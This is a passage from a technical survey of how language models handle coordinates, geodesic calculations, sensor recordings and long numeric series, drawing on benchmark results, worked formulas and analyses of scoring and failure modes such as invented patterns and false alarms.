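Interpolation means finding a point partway along a great circle, such as a quarter of the way from one city to another.

Truong and colleagues score numerical tasks as one minus the mean percentage error, so a distance score of 99.9% means that answers were off by 0.1% on average, not that 99.9% of them were exact. In the Brazilian example, a 0.1% error is 2.3 km. The measure suits distances but not bearings, where answering 4° instead of 2° counts as a 100% error.

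The paper also lists tolerances for each task. For interpolation the tolerance is 0.01°, or about a kilometre, and the scores only make sense as the share of answers within it. In one printed example, GPT-4.1 places the midpoint of a 4,200 km route 8 km from the correct point. Its coordinates are wrong by about 0.1%, but the paper counts the answer as a failure, and GPT-4.1 scores only 11.4% on the task. GPT-5.1's score of 71.4% therefore probably means that about seven in ten of its points were within about a kilometre, which is better than the score suggests if read as a percentage error.

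The models' reasoning settings also differed. The GPT-5 models ran at low reasoning effort, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen models ran with reasoning off. The models with reasoning off could still write out calculations before the final answer, but the difference in settings probably explains part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Even so, it is fairly clear that the strong models computed distance and bearing accurately, while the weaker models made large errors on both. The test only used cities 50 km or more apart. No published test seems to check distances of a few metres between successive points of a track.

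The task that asks models to choose north, south, east or west deserves much less trust. GPT-5.1 scores only 70.7% on it, which is odd because the model computes bearings almost perfectly. The paper's summary gives "West" as the direction from a point in Portugal, (40.25, −8.39), to one in Kenya, (0.06, 34.29), though Kenya lies to the south-east. The full version of the question asks for the direction from Kenya to Portugal. That bearing is 321°, which is closest to north among the four options, but the printed answer is still "West". The released data is worth checking before relying on this task.

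### Where longer calculations break down

Calculating the distance between two points takes about six evaluations of sines, cosines and other functions. Interpolation takes about 15, because the model must convert both points into three-dimensional vectors, combine them in the right proportions and convert the result back into angles. Calculating the area of a triangle takes about 20, and the test includes polygons with up to six corners. Small errors can accumulate over these steps.

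Areas have a further difficulty. One question concerns a triangle with two corners in Morocco and one in Tunisia. If a, b and c are its sides (as angles seen from the centre of the Earth) and s is half their sum, the area is

```
tan(E/4) = √( tan(s/2) · tan((s−a)/2) · tan((s−b)/2) · tan((s−c)/2) )
area = R² · E
```

The correct area is 30,829 km². The triangle is long and thin. Its longest side, c, is about 1,600 km, and half its perimeter, s, is only 1.2 km longer than c. The formula depends on that difference, so if the model gets c wrong by 1 km, or 0.06%, the area changes by 20% to 25%. An average distance error of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, is too large here.

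Treating the sides as straight lines on a flat grid of degrees gives an area of about 54,000 km², which is 75% too large, because the great circles curve northwards between the corners.

This affects rounder polygons less, so it can't account for all the zeros in the table. In some answers the model never did the calculation. Asked for the area of a polygon in Australia, GPT-4.1 named the right formula and wrote that an "approximate calculation yields" 2.2 million km², but the true area was 371,518 km². Mistakes of this size also make the zeros hard to interpret. If the score is based on percentage error, a few such mistakes can push a model's average error past 100% even when its other answers are close.

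Conversion to a map grid fails in a similar way. For a town in Kenya, GPT-4.1 gave a northing (the grid's north–south coordinate) of 985,045 m instead of 9,850,361 m. The leading digits are right, but a missing digit moves the town by almost 9,000 km. In conversions to the grid that web maps use, the east–west coordinate takes one multiplication, and models usually got it right. Most of their errors were in the north–south coordinate, which takes a tangent and a logarithm.

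Fine-tuning improved some of these results and worsened others. Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 34,680 of their questions. Its score rose from 0 to 25.9% on polygon area and from 6.4% to 25.3% on interpolation, but fell from 90.5% to 78.2% on bearings and from 99.7% to 82.6% on telling apart cities that share a name. Across the nine calculation tasks, its score rose by only 4.3 points, even though it was trained on the same tasks it was tested on.

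### Noisy coordinates and prior knowledge

Real GPS readings contain errors, so it matters whether small shifts in coordinates change a model's answers. *GPSBench* tested this by randomly shifting the coordinates of cities, with a standard deviation of up to 1 km, and asking models to name the place. At every noise level, the models named the right country about 80% of the time and the right city 6% to 9% of the time. Truong and colleagues conclude that the models understand coordinates instead of recalling memorized strings.

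The result counts against recall of exact strings, since even a 10 m shift changes the last digits, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Moving a point by a kilometre seldom changes its country and often leaves it in the same city, so accuracy should hardly have changed. The test also covered only place names, not tasks such as measuring a walk, which a kilometre of noise would ruin.

Including coordinates in the prompt can correct a model's false assumptions about where places are. People and models tend to assume, wrongly, that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. GPT-4.1 answered seven of ten questions of this type correctly without coordinates and all ten with them. On eight questions that test other distortions of mental maps, it got none right with or without coordinates.

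### Finding an object from several sensors

Some sensors report a distance or an angle to an object, and the software has to work out the position. Suppose sensors at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) measure distances of 5, √65 and √45. Each distance defines a circle around its sensor. Subtracting the equations of the circles removes the squares:

```
x² + y² = 25        (x−10)² + y² = 65   →   −20x + 100 = 40   →   x = 3
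                    x² + (y−10)² = 45   →   −20y + 100 = 20   →   y = 4
```

Real readings contain noise, so the circles don't quite meet at one point, and a program looks for the point that fits best. If the sensors are close together, small errors in the readings can cause large errors in the estimated position.

Quan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models*, gave models four such readings as text, with about 1% noise, for an object somewhere on a 10 × 10 grid. These are the typical errors without tools, in grid units, leaving out the most extreme results:

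| Model (May 2025 or earlier) | From distances | From angles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.79 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.26 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 0.039 | 0.117 |
| o3 | 0.036 | 0.126 |

Always guessing the centre of the grid would give an error of 2.9 if each coordinate is measured separately, or 4.1 if the error is the straight-line distance. GPT-4o's answers may therefore have been little better than a guess when it worked from angles. When working from distances, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were more than 30 times as accurate as GPT-4o. o3 also did better than Quan and colleagues' conventional comparison program, which had trouble with clustered sensors.

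The older models' failure does not apply to language models in general. It had disappeared in the reasoning models months before the *GPSBench* results, and GPT-4o's error when working from distances fell by 99% when it could write code.

Tracking a moving object was harder. Some sensors dropped out at random, so the models had to use information from earlier moments, and o3's error when it worked from distances rose to 0.67.

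### Filling a gap in a route

In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Truong, Lau and Qi, October 2025), models had to reconstruct a missing stretch of a real GPS track. They received the end points, a summary of the movement before and after the gap, and a description of the nearby roads. Without navigation tools, a model first planned a path from road to road and then wrote coordinates for each step. The score combines the share of the true route within 10 m of the reconstruction and the share of the reconstruction within 10 m of the true route.

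| Method | Short gaps | Long gaps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 69.9 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.4 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.6 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Straight line | 65.7 | 25.0 | 45.4 |

GPT-4.1 nearly matched Google Maps at filling gaps in a traveller's route, although Google Maps suggests a good route, which may not be the one the traveller took. On short gaps, a straight line beat every language model except GPT-4.1. It also came slightly closer to the true route on average across all gaps.

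Little of this required geometry, since about 84% of the coordinates that GPT-4.1 wrote were copied from the road data. The direction of its steps differed from its own plan by 55° on average, compared with 90° for random directions. Truong and colleagues consider anything under 90° acceptable, and curved roads explain some of the difference, but 55° is more than the angle between east and north-east, and many drivers would find directions that far off unacceptable.

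On a separate set of tracks, GPT-4.1 did best when it didn't have to work out road directions from coordinates. It scored 39.9 with no road data. Adding the full road data, with every coordinate, raised the score only to 42.3 and lengthened the prompt from 780 tokens to almost 24,000. Planning the path first raised the score to 45.2. Replacing the coordinates at the planning stage with a list of which roads connect raised it to 52.3, and adding each road's direction, calculated in advance by a program, raised it to 58.7 with fewer than 11,000 tokens.

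### Driving data

Driving software keeps a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, which is easy to write as text. Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025), in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, took 100 simulated collisions and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro which obstacle had hit the car. They described each scene in three ways:

| Description of the scene | Accuracy |
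|---|---|
| x and y positions on a map | under 25% for every model |
| Positions relative to the car, with directions and movements in words | about 75% |
| Distance and time to collision, already calculated | over 90% |

The first version requires a calculation that is easy to overlook. To find out whether another vehicle is ahead, a model has to subtract its own car's position and rotate the result by the car's heading θ:

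```
ahead    =  Δx · cos θ + Δy · sin θ
sideways = −Δx · sin θ + Δy · cos θ
```

If the car is at (100, 50) with a heading of 30° and another vehicle is at (110, 56), the coordinate differences are 10 and 6. The other vehicle is 11.7 m ahead and only 0.2 m to the side. It is directly in the car's path, which is hard to see from the coordinates alone.

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 12 m gap that shrinks by 4 m per second leaves 3 seconds. Once the prompt contains that value for every obstacle, finding the most dangerous one is little more than picking the smallest number, which a line of code could do. The grading was fairly lenient, since an answer counted if the model labelled the right obstacle a near-collision. The jump from under 25% to about 75% can't be credited to the new coordinates alone, because the second version also described in words where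 each obstacle was and whether it was approaching. The models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones.

### Objects in three dimensions

The best evidence on recent models comes from indoor scenes. Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, wrote the objects in a room as JSON, each with a label, a centre and three side lengths in metres. In a simplified form, a lamp and a window might look like this:

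```
[{"label":"lamp",  "center":[1.2,0.5,1.1],"size":[0.3,0.3,0.5]},
 {"label":"window","center":[3.1,1.4,1.6],"size":[0.1,1.2,1.0]}]
```

The distance between the centres needs no trigonometry:

```
√(1.9² + 0.9² + 0.5²) = 2.16 m
```

In November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 68.6% on 800 questions about distances, directions, sizes and routes when it saw only frames from a video of the room. When it also had an exact list of the objects, it scored 94.8%. Five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 85.5% and 95.5% with the exact list. Each answered in a single call without measuring tools. Some questions only require looking up a size or counting entries, so the scores overstate the models' skill at geometry. Still, they are strong evidence that current models can use coordinates in text.

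Errors in the list are a bigger problem. When Kocour and colleagues used lists that software had built from the video, Gemini's score on all the benchmark's questions rose only from 67.5% to 73.6%. Removing an object that was the subject of a question eliminated two thirds of the benefit of an exact list, while adding unrelated objects made hardly any difference. The model often followed the list even when the video contradicted it. One list lacked a lamp and had a window that was too large, and Gemini put the distance between the two at 0.34 m instead of 2.2 m. Its answers about object size got worse with the software's lists because it repeated the dimensions of boxes that covered only part of a large object.

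Gemini still did better with those lists alone than with the video alone, scoring 60.1% against 48.8% on distances and 83.0% against 72.0% on directions. A program that does the geometry can get more accurate answers from exact boxes, and in *DeSpatial* (2026) an agent with measuring tools was close to perfect on five such tasks.

Recognizing a whole shape is harder than relating two objects. A crystal's symmetry, for example, depends on the positions of all its atoms, so a model can't find it by subtracting one atom's coordinates from another's. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models*, gave 17 models the exact atomic positions in 210 crystals and asked about their symmetry. All 17 did better with coordinates than with images, but the three frontier models still got 8% to 21% of the crystals wrong, although standard software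 can determine the symmetry from the same numbers. The task also requires some knowledge of crystallography, so not every mistake is a failure of geometry.

Tests of raw lidar data written as digits are hard to find. Lidar measures distances to points with laser pulses. A scan of 30,000 points contains 90,000 coordinates, or about 450,000 tokens at five tokens each. The system in *Retrieve-to-Localize* (2026) passes the points through an encoder instead. When coordinates appear in a question, it rounds them to steps of 0.25 m and gives each step its own token, so 432 tokens cover the 108 m range of an axis. The rounding error is at most 12.5 cm along each axis, which is small compared with a car but not with a kerb.

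## Long recordings and reasoning about time

A minute of data from the three-axis wristband contains 18,000 readings. A question about one moment concerns only a few of them, and a model has to find those before it can reason about them. Names and headings usually stand out in ordinary text, but a recording contains thousands of values that look almost the same, such as 0.94 and 0.95, and often only their position tells them apart.

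The search gets harder as the list grows. Attention converts its relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. If the right token scores a points higher than n − 1 equally irrelevant ones, its weight is

```
weight = e^a / (e^a + n − 1)
```

If the right token's attention score exceeds every other token's by a = 6, it gets 93% of the attention among 32 tokens, 44% among 512 and 2% among 18,000. To keep 93% among 18,000 tokens, its lead would have to rise from 6 to about 12.4.

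### Operations on a short recording

Suppose a wrist starts and stops moving while a program records its z axis ten times per second:

```
0.94 0.95 0.94 0.95 0.94 1.32 1.05 0.81 0.88 1.02
1.35 1.06 0.80 0.87 1.01 1.33 1.04 0.94 0.95 0.94
```

The simplest task is to find the value at a given time. The reading at 1.2 seconds has index 1.2 × 10 = 12, counting from zero, so it is the thirteenth value, 0.80. A model that takes the twelfth value instead gets 1.06.

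To count events, the model has to merge neighbouring readings and decide how long a pause must be to separate two events. For example, six readings exceed 1.03 g, but they form only three peaks.

To locate an event, the model must find when it starts and when it ends. Researchers often score such answers by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true intervals by the total time they cover. If a movement lasts from 0.5 to 1.7 seconds, an answer of 0.7 to 1.9 seconds overlaps it for 1.0 second out of a total of 1.4 and scores 0.71. An answer that starts at 1.8 seconds scores zero because it doesn't overlap the movement.

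The period of a signal is the time between repetitions. If three peaks are each five readings, or 0.5 seconds, apart, the signal has two peaks per second. A model that misses the middle peak gets half that rate. Programs usually avoid this error by comparing the series with shifted copies of itself and choosing the shift that matches best. For a minute of one axis at 100 readings per second, testing 200 shifts takes about 1.2 million multiplications, far too many for a model to write out.

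Aligning two channels means finding how far one runs ahead of the other. If an ankle sensor peaks at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 seconds and a wrist sensor peaks at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, the ankle leads by 0.2 seconds. But each ankle peak after the first also comes 0.3 seconds after a wrist peak, so the repeating part of the signal is consistent with either channel leading. The model has to compare the first or last peaks to tell which one does.

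### Gaps, uneven sampling and timestamps

If the readings from 0.7 to 0.9 seconds are missing and the program writes the rest without timestamps, the list shows no gap and every later reading shifts three places earlier. The value from 1.2 seconds seems to come from 0.9 seconds, and the first two peaks appear 0.2 seconds apart instead of 0.5.

Uneven sampling distorts averages even when every value is correct. Suppose a watch records heart rate every ten minutes at rest and every minute during exercise. In one hour, it takes 5 readings of 60 beats per minute over 50 minutes of rest and 10 readings of 150 over 10 minutes of exercise:

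```
average over readings = (5 × 60 + 10 × 150) / 15  = 120
average over time     = (50 × 60 + 10 × 150) / 60 = 75
```

Timestamps make both problems visible, but using them requires clock arithmetic. The time from 10:45 to 11:15 is 30 minutes, but subtracting 1045 from 1115 gives 70. A night's sleep from 23:00 to 07:00 normally lasts eight hours, but nine when the clocks go back, and a timestamp without a time zone doesn't show the change. A program can avoid these errors by writing elapsed seconds, as in the wristband's CSV, and supplying the date separately.

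### Finding a position in a list

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SepSeq*, gave nine models lists of 2 to 512 numbers. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. None ran code in the main test. Accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew, even though the longest of these prompts had only about 3,600 tokens. The researchers then replaced every sixteenth separator with a line break:

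| Average accuracy of nine models | One long line | Line break every 16 values |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the last 1 in a list of zeros and ones | 38.8% | 86.6% |
| Number of ones in such a list | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Index of the largest whole number | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| Index of the largest decimal | 63.9% | 81.0% |
| Questions about weather records | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| Questions about stock prices | 13.2% | 27.4% |

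A random guess at an index in a list of 100 would be right 1% of the time, so all the index scores are far above chance. Models found the largest number much more often than the last 1. This is consistent with lookalike tokens being the problem, since the largest value differs from its neighbours and the 1s are all identical.

Sun and colleagues argue that a line break draws attention to itself and leaves less for the values on earlier lines. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the same reasoning it would also leave less for the values the model needs. The line breaks may simply help the model count. With 16 values per line, it can find a value's index by multiplying the number of full lines before it by 16 and adding the value's position in its own line.

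A CSV file with one record per line already has such breaks, so these results apply mostly to layouts that write a whole channel as one list, as Ji and colleagues did. One fix is to start a new line every ten readings and begin it with the time, which adds about 10% to the token count.

In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in a short list more reliably than they retrieved an item by its position, especially an item near the end of the list. Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters correctly counted lists of up to 20 items in 78%, 96% and 100% of cases.

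Copying tests suggest that accuracy drops suddenly beyond a certain list length, though the models may not be the cause. Sun and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-30B copy lists of three-decimal numbers, which look much like sensor readings. The version without reasoning perfectly copied all 150 lists of up to 256 numbers, but only 7 of 50 lists of 257 to 512 numbers. If errors were independent, a 14% success rate on the longer lists would imply about 37% at half the length, not the observed 100%.

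A cap on output length could produce this pattern, though the paper does not mention one. A cap of 2,048 tokens would cut off lists of more than about 300 numbers, so roughly a sixth of the lists in the longer group would fit. It would also explain why the reasoning version did worse, copying only 16 of 50 lists of 129 to 256 numbers, because its reasoning would use up some of the tokens.

### Locating events in long recordings

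The most demanding test of event location, in *TimeRLM* (Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues, 2026), uses artificial recordings of 16,384 to 131,072 readings per channel, with inserted events such as a spike, a shift in level or a burst of noise. Most events last between 8 and 256 readings, which at 100 Hz would be less than three seconds in a recording of up to 22 minutes. In one recording, the event runs from reading 103,194 to 103,352. An answer 158 readings too late, an error of 0.12% of the recording's length, would score zero.

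The researchers published the test, called AnomalyXL, in August 2026. They gave GPT-5.5 the data as digits, as a plot, or as a file that it could analyse with code. When the digits did not fit in the context window, they kept only readings at regular intervals. Scores run from 0 to 1. The second column gives the score for always answering that there is no event, or that the two channels are unrelated:

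| Task | Same answer every time | Digits | Plot | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of one event | 0.195 | 0.096 | 0.329 | 0.677 |
| All events in 16 channels | 0.230 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.461 |
| Lead or lag between two channels | 0.350 | 0.212 | 0.753 | 0.958 |

When GPT-5.5 read the data directly, it did worse on all three tasks than a program that ignored the data. It scored 0.001 on a fourth task, in which every recording contained an event and the model had to identify the event's type, start and end. Most of its 0.096 score on the first task therefore probably came from recordings without an event. It did poorly even on those, since the total score implies that it correctly reported "no event" in at most 19 of 39 cases.

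Zumarraga and colleagues also turned some of the same recordings into multiple-choice questions, and the results were very different. Given the recordings as digits, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 score of 0.89 on whether an event was present, where always answering "yes" would score about 0.47. It scored 0.62 on which quarter of the recording the event began in, with five options, and 0.77 on the event's approximate size. Each score comes from only 40 or 42 questions, but the gap between the multiple-choice and exact-interval results is too large to be chance. A conventional program with no language model showed the same split, scoring 0.98 on the quarter and 0.16 on the exact interval. Scores on approximate questions are therefore weak evidence of whether a system can find the exact moment.

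Running code instead of reading digits also made little difference on approximate questions about real data. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 51.6% of 306 multiple-choice questions about software monitoring records when it read the data as text and 54.6% when it used code.

The effect of length is harder to judge from this test. GPT-5.5's score for locating events on plots fell from 0.48 at 16,384 readings to 0.16 at 131,072. Its average over three tasks stayed between 0.18 and 0.23 at every length when it was given the readings as digits. That steady average doesn't rule out an effect of length, because thinning shortens long recordings in the prompt and a score this low has little room to fall. Thinning probably isn't the main cause of the low scores on single channels, because keeping even one reading in ten would leave several readings from most events.

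### Overall shape and exact values

Questions in other benchmarks are mostly about the general shape of a series. *TimeSeriesExam* (Cai, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024) uses generated multiple-choice questions about trends, noise, similarity, anomalies and whether one series helps predict another. The current version has 763 questions about artificial series, usually 128 values long. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller models each series either as a plot or as text, with values truncated to one decimal place. Plots generally worked better, perhaps partly because truncation turns both 0.91 and 0.98 into 0.9. The number of answer options varies, so the exam has no single chance level.

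*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an extension from April 2026, used an AI agent to write 857 questions about real data, namely heart recordings, other hospital data, stock prices and weather. GPT-5 averaged 51.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Both models saw the data as plots, so these scores don't measure how well they read it as text.

For one set of 197 questions about heartbeats, Gwiazda and colleagues also supplied the data as digits. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 40.1%, a difference of three questions, and o3-mini and Qwen2.5-VL had similarly small drops. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell further, from 49.7% to 42.1%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the length of the text, but they did not test this by varying the length.

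Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MMTS-BENCH*, tested direct reading more broadly, with 2,424 questions in four sets. These are the scores when the models received the data as text:

| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe or measure artificial series | 51% | 48% | 42% |
| Interpret real series | 72% | 68% | 62% |
| Pick the most similar of four series | 82% | 79% | 50% |
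| Match series with descriptions | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Random guessing would score 37.5% on interpreting real series and 25% on picking among four options. Models can get near-perfect scores on descriptions with little reading of exact positions. Yin and colleagues suggest that models can often match a description by checking simple clues such as the highest and lowest values.

Models did much worse on numerical questions about one part of a series than on numerical questions overall. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. GPT-4o got 13% of these local questions right, against 43% of all the numerical questions. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, got 19% and 45%. Giving GPT-4o a plot along with the digits raised its local score to 31%. Models were also weaker on repeating patterns than on any other feature of a series. In another test, GPT-4o recognized wave shapes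 at close to chance level when it read 500 values as digits.

Series length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on this benchmark (less than 0.08 in either direction), but the correlation was −0.59 on HEARTS, a benchmark of health data. Both results can be right, because a longer series often makes an overall trend easier to see but a single value harder to find. Neither correlation isolates the effect of length, since the questions and the data also change from one series to the next.

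Surveys of the questions people ask suggest that exact times matter. In *SensorQA* (Reichman, Yu and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers wrote 5,648 questions about the daily activities of 60 people who had carried phones and watches for up to three months. About two thirds of the questions were about when something happened, how long it lasted or which activity took more time.

The best model answered 28% of the questions correctly, and durations and clock times were the hardest answers to get right. It had been trained on similar questions and was given charts of the activities. A model with comparable training but no sensor data got 26.5%, so the charts added little. None of the systems received the raw readings as digits, so the benchmark is better evidence of what interests people than of how well models read sensor data.

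### What downsampling saves and destroys

Keeping one reading in ten cuts a minute of wristband data from 90,000 tokens to 9,000. The cost depends on how fast the signal changes. According to the Nyquist limit, evenly spaced samples can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate. Faster movements don't disappear from the data. They turn up at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing:

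```
apparent frequency = | f − m · fs |
```

Here f is the true frequency, fs is the new sampling rate, and m is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

| Movement | True frequency | Appears at 10 Hz sampling | Appears at 1 Hz sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 0.25 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 0.25 Hz |
| Walking | 1.8 Hz | 1.8 Hz | 0.2 Hz |
| Hand tremor | 6.3 Hz | 3.7 Hz | 0.3 Hz |
| Vibrating machine | 23 Hz | 3 Hz | 0 Hz |

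With one reading per second, a steady walk looks like slow breathing, and a vibrating machine seems still. No model can detect the error from the remaining readings, because a real movement at the lower frequency would produce the same numbers.

Averaging readings before discarding them reduces the problem but does not remove it. Averaging each group of ten readings at 100 Hz shrinks the tremor to just under half its true size, and what remains still appears at 3.7 Hz. A proper low-pass filter, which removes fast changes before the program thins the data, works better. Averaging over a second, as Liu and colleagues did, shrinks the rhythm of walking to about a tenth of its true size, which is fine for measuring overall activity but not for counting steps.

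Downsampling can remove short events entirely. If an impact lasts w readings and the program keeps one reading in k, the chance that at least one reading of the impact survives is w/k when w is smaller than k. For an impact lasting five readings at 100 Hz, that chance is 50% at 10 Hz and 5% at 1 Hz. Storing each second's minimum, mean and maximum preserves the height of the impact with three numbers per channel instead of 100, but loses its exact time and the number of impacts.

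A program can send the model a summary of the recording first, then the full readings for any few seconds that matter. This works only if the summary keeps the details that show which seconds matter.

### Larger context windows and reasoning models

A larger context window reduces the need for downsampling, but it doesn't make positions easier to find. The nine models in the list experiments made errors on prompts of a few thousand tokens, far short of their context limits.

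Reasoning helps with some of these tasks. On the list and record questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B averaged 71.4%, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary version. Adding line breaks raised these averages to 90.2% and 72.1%, respectively, so reasoning and a better layout each fixed errors that the other did not.

However, reasoning models can also fail on long lists. One such model, QwQ-32B, gave no usable answer to 27% of the questions. On Yin and colleagues' numerical questions, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on local questions from 7% to 20% but lowered its overall score from 38% to 32%.

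GPT-5.5's failure to locate events is the strongest evidence from 2026 that the problem outlasted those older models, but GPT-5.5 is no longer current, and newer models may do better. GPT-6.1 Sol added 1,000-digit numbers almost perfectly, which required matching positions across two long strings, so the best models may be able to read a few hundred values exactly. Confidence is less justified for thousands of separate items, since the order of 2,000 items still strongly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy.

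For recordings of an hour or more, even an error-free model would exceed its context window if it wrote down each reading it checked. One channel at 100 Hz would take about 1.8 million tokens an hour, more than a million-token window can hold.

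## Invented patterns and ignored readings

An answer is grounded if the readings determine it. Models sometimes give ungrounded answers that describe patterns the readings don't contain, or that would have been the same whatever the readings were. Both kinds of answer can sound confident and plausible.

### Rules for random numbers

Pure noise contains short stretches that look meaningful, so a model that looks for a pattern will usually find one to cite. Five independent random values are in rising order once in 120 times, so a minute of noise on one axis of the wristband (6,000 readings) would contain about 50 stretches of five rising values.

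Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, measured the tendency to invent patterns using whole numbers. They gave five models the first five values of each of 724 series and asked them to explain the regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed a rule except for one value that was off by 1, and 200 were random. An answer was acceptable if it fitted all five numbers, even if a different rule had produced them. For series without a clear rule, "random" was also acceptable.

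| Acceptable answers | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic series | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, one value off by 1 | 16% | 52% | 57% | 63% | 21% | 42% |
| Random but always rising | 7% | 66% | 56% | 44% | 4% | 35% |
| Random | 8% | 52% | 43% | 31% | 0% | 27% |

The three models in the middle columns are reasoning models, and they did much better than the other two. All five date from April 2025 or earlier.

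Many of the invented rules fit only the start of a series. GPT-4.1 described 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24. That works for the first two steps, but the third gives 40 instead of 25. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. Reversing 54 and adding 29 gives 74, but reversing 74 and subtracting 29 gives 18, not 24. Other answers from o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes, and didn't fit their series either.

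The series with one wrong value most resemble a sensor log. o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as a simple arithmetic progression that adds 8 each time, although the last step is 7. In a temperature log or a list of heartbeat times, the one value that breaks the pattern may be the reason somebody asked the model about the data.

### How much the question contributes

The prompt implies that a regularity exists, so a model may invent one. Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the test with an added sentence allowing the model to call the series random if it found no significant regularity. Acceptable answers on random series rose from 26.8% to 78.0% on average. Llama 3.3 went from 0% to 86%, GPT-4.1 from 8% to 83%, o3 from 52% to 94% and o4-mini from 43% to 97%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve, at 30%.

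For four of the five models, the wording of the question caused most of the problem on fully random series. With the extra sentence, scores on arithmetic series stayed at 100%, and scores on the other two kinds of regular series improved slightly.

The new prompt helped less with random series that always rise, where the average score reached only 56%. A rising series looks as if it follows a rule, as does slow drift in a sensor's readings. Part of the improvement on nearly regular series is also doubtful, because the scoring gave credit for calling them random. On series whose steps grow by a fixed amount, with one value off by 1, o4-mini's score rose from 64% to 86%, but it called 59% of them random. A user given that answer would miss both the trend and the faulty value.

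Every series in the test has a valid rule, because a polynomial with five coefficients can pass through any five points. Having many possible rules should have made the task easier, since any rule that fitted was acceptable. o3 found a valid rule for 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, where the values in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. The rejected answers failed because they contradicted numbers in the prompt.

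The model o3 graded all 3,620 answers from the main test, including its own. On 21 answers that the researchers also graded by hand, o3 agreed with them on which were acceptable in all but one case, where it wrongly rejected the answer. A sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to 24%. Even if o3 had wrongly rejected 24% of all answers, nearly half of the answers on random series would still have been wrong.

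When o3 graded its own 100 explanations of random series, it rejected 48. Ishikawa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model states patterns it can recognize as false. Comparing o3's explanations with its grading is not quite fair, because the grading prompt also included how the series had been generated. Still, the result suggests that asking the model in a separate request to check its rule against every value is an easy precaution.

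### False alarms in sensor data

When a model monitors a sensor, the patterns it invents become false alarms. GPT-5.5 often raised false alarms when reading the *TimeRLM* recordings as digits, as did Qwen Plus when checking tables for faulty rows.

The best figures from real signals concern heartbeats. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Detector*, used recordings from bed sensors, which pick up the small movements that each heartbeat causes in the body. A program first listed the local high and low points in each ten-second stretch. The model then had to say which of them were heartbeats. Li and colleagues compared three general models with a 3-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for the task:

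| Model | Reported beats that were real | Real beats found | Average error in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 97% | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 92% | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 94% | 23 |
| Fine-tuned model | 94% | 95% | 1.4 |

For every 100 real heartbeats, GPT-5 reported about 197, and 100 of those were false. Small timing errors can't explain the false beats, because a beat reported slightly too early or late would count as both false and missed, and GPT-5 missed only 3% of real beats.

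The time format may have contributed. In the printed samples, each reading has a clock time that advances one full second for every hundredth of a second recorded, so heartbeats appear about 96 seconds apart. If the general models received the same format and took it literally, the true rhythm would have looked impossibly slow, and extra beats would have made it more plausible. Li and colleagues do not mention whether these models could run code.

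One of their printed examples contains a false alarm of another kind. The fine-tuned model correctly located 11 heartbeats, between 0.91 and 1.01 seconds apart, and concluded that the person had "bradycardia with arrhythmia", a slow and irregular heartbeat. But the rate was about 62 beats per minute, and bradycardia usually means fewer than 60. Intervals that vary by 5% either way are also normal for a healthy person at rest. The model also said the diagnosis was consistent with the description of the signal. The sample prompt describes the recording as an "Arrhythmia BCG signal", which probably comes from the name of the dataset, but the dataset also includes people with a normal rhythm.

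Even a low rate of false alarms can make a monitor useless if real events are rare. Let p be the share of time windows that contain an event, s the share of events that the model detects and f the share of normal windows that it flags by mistake. Then

```
share of alarms that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)
```

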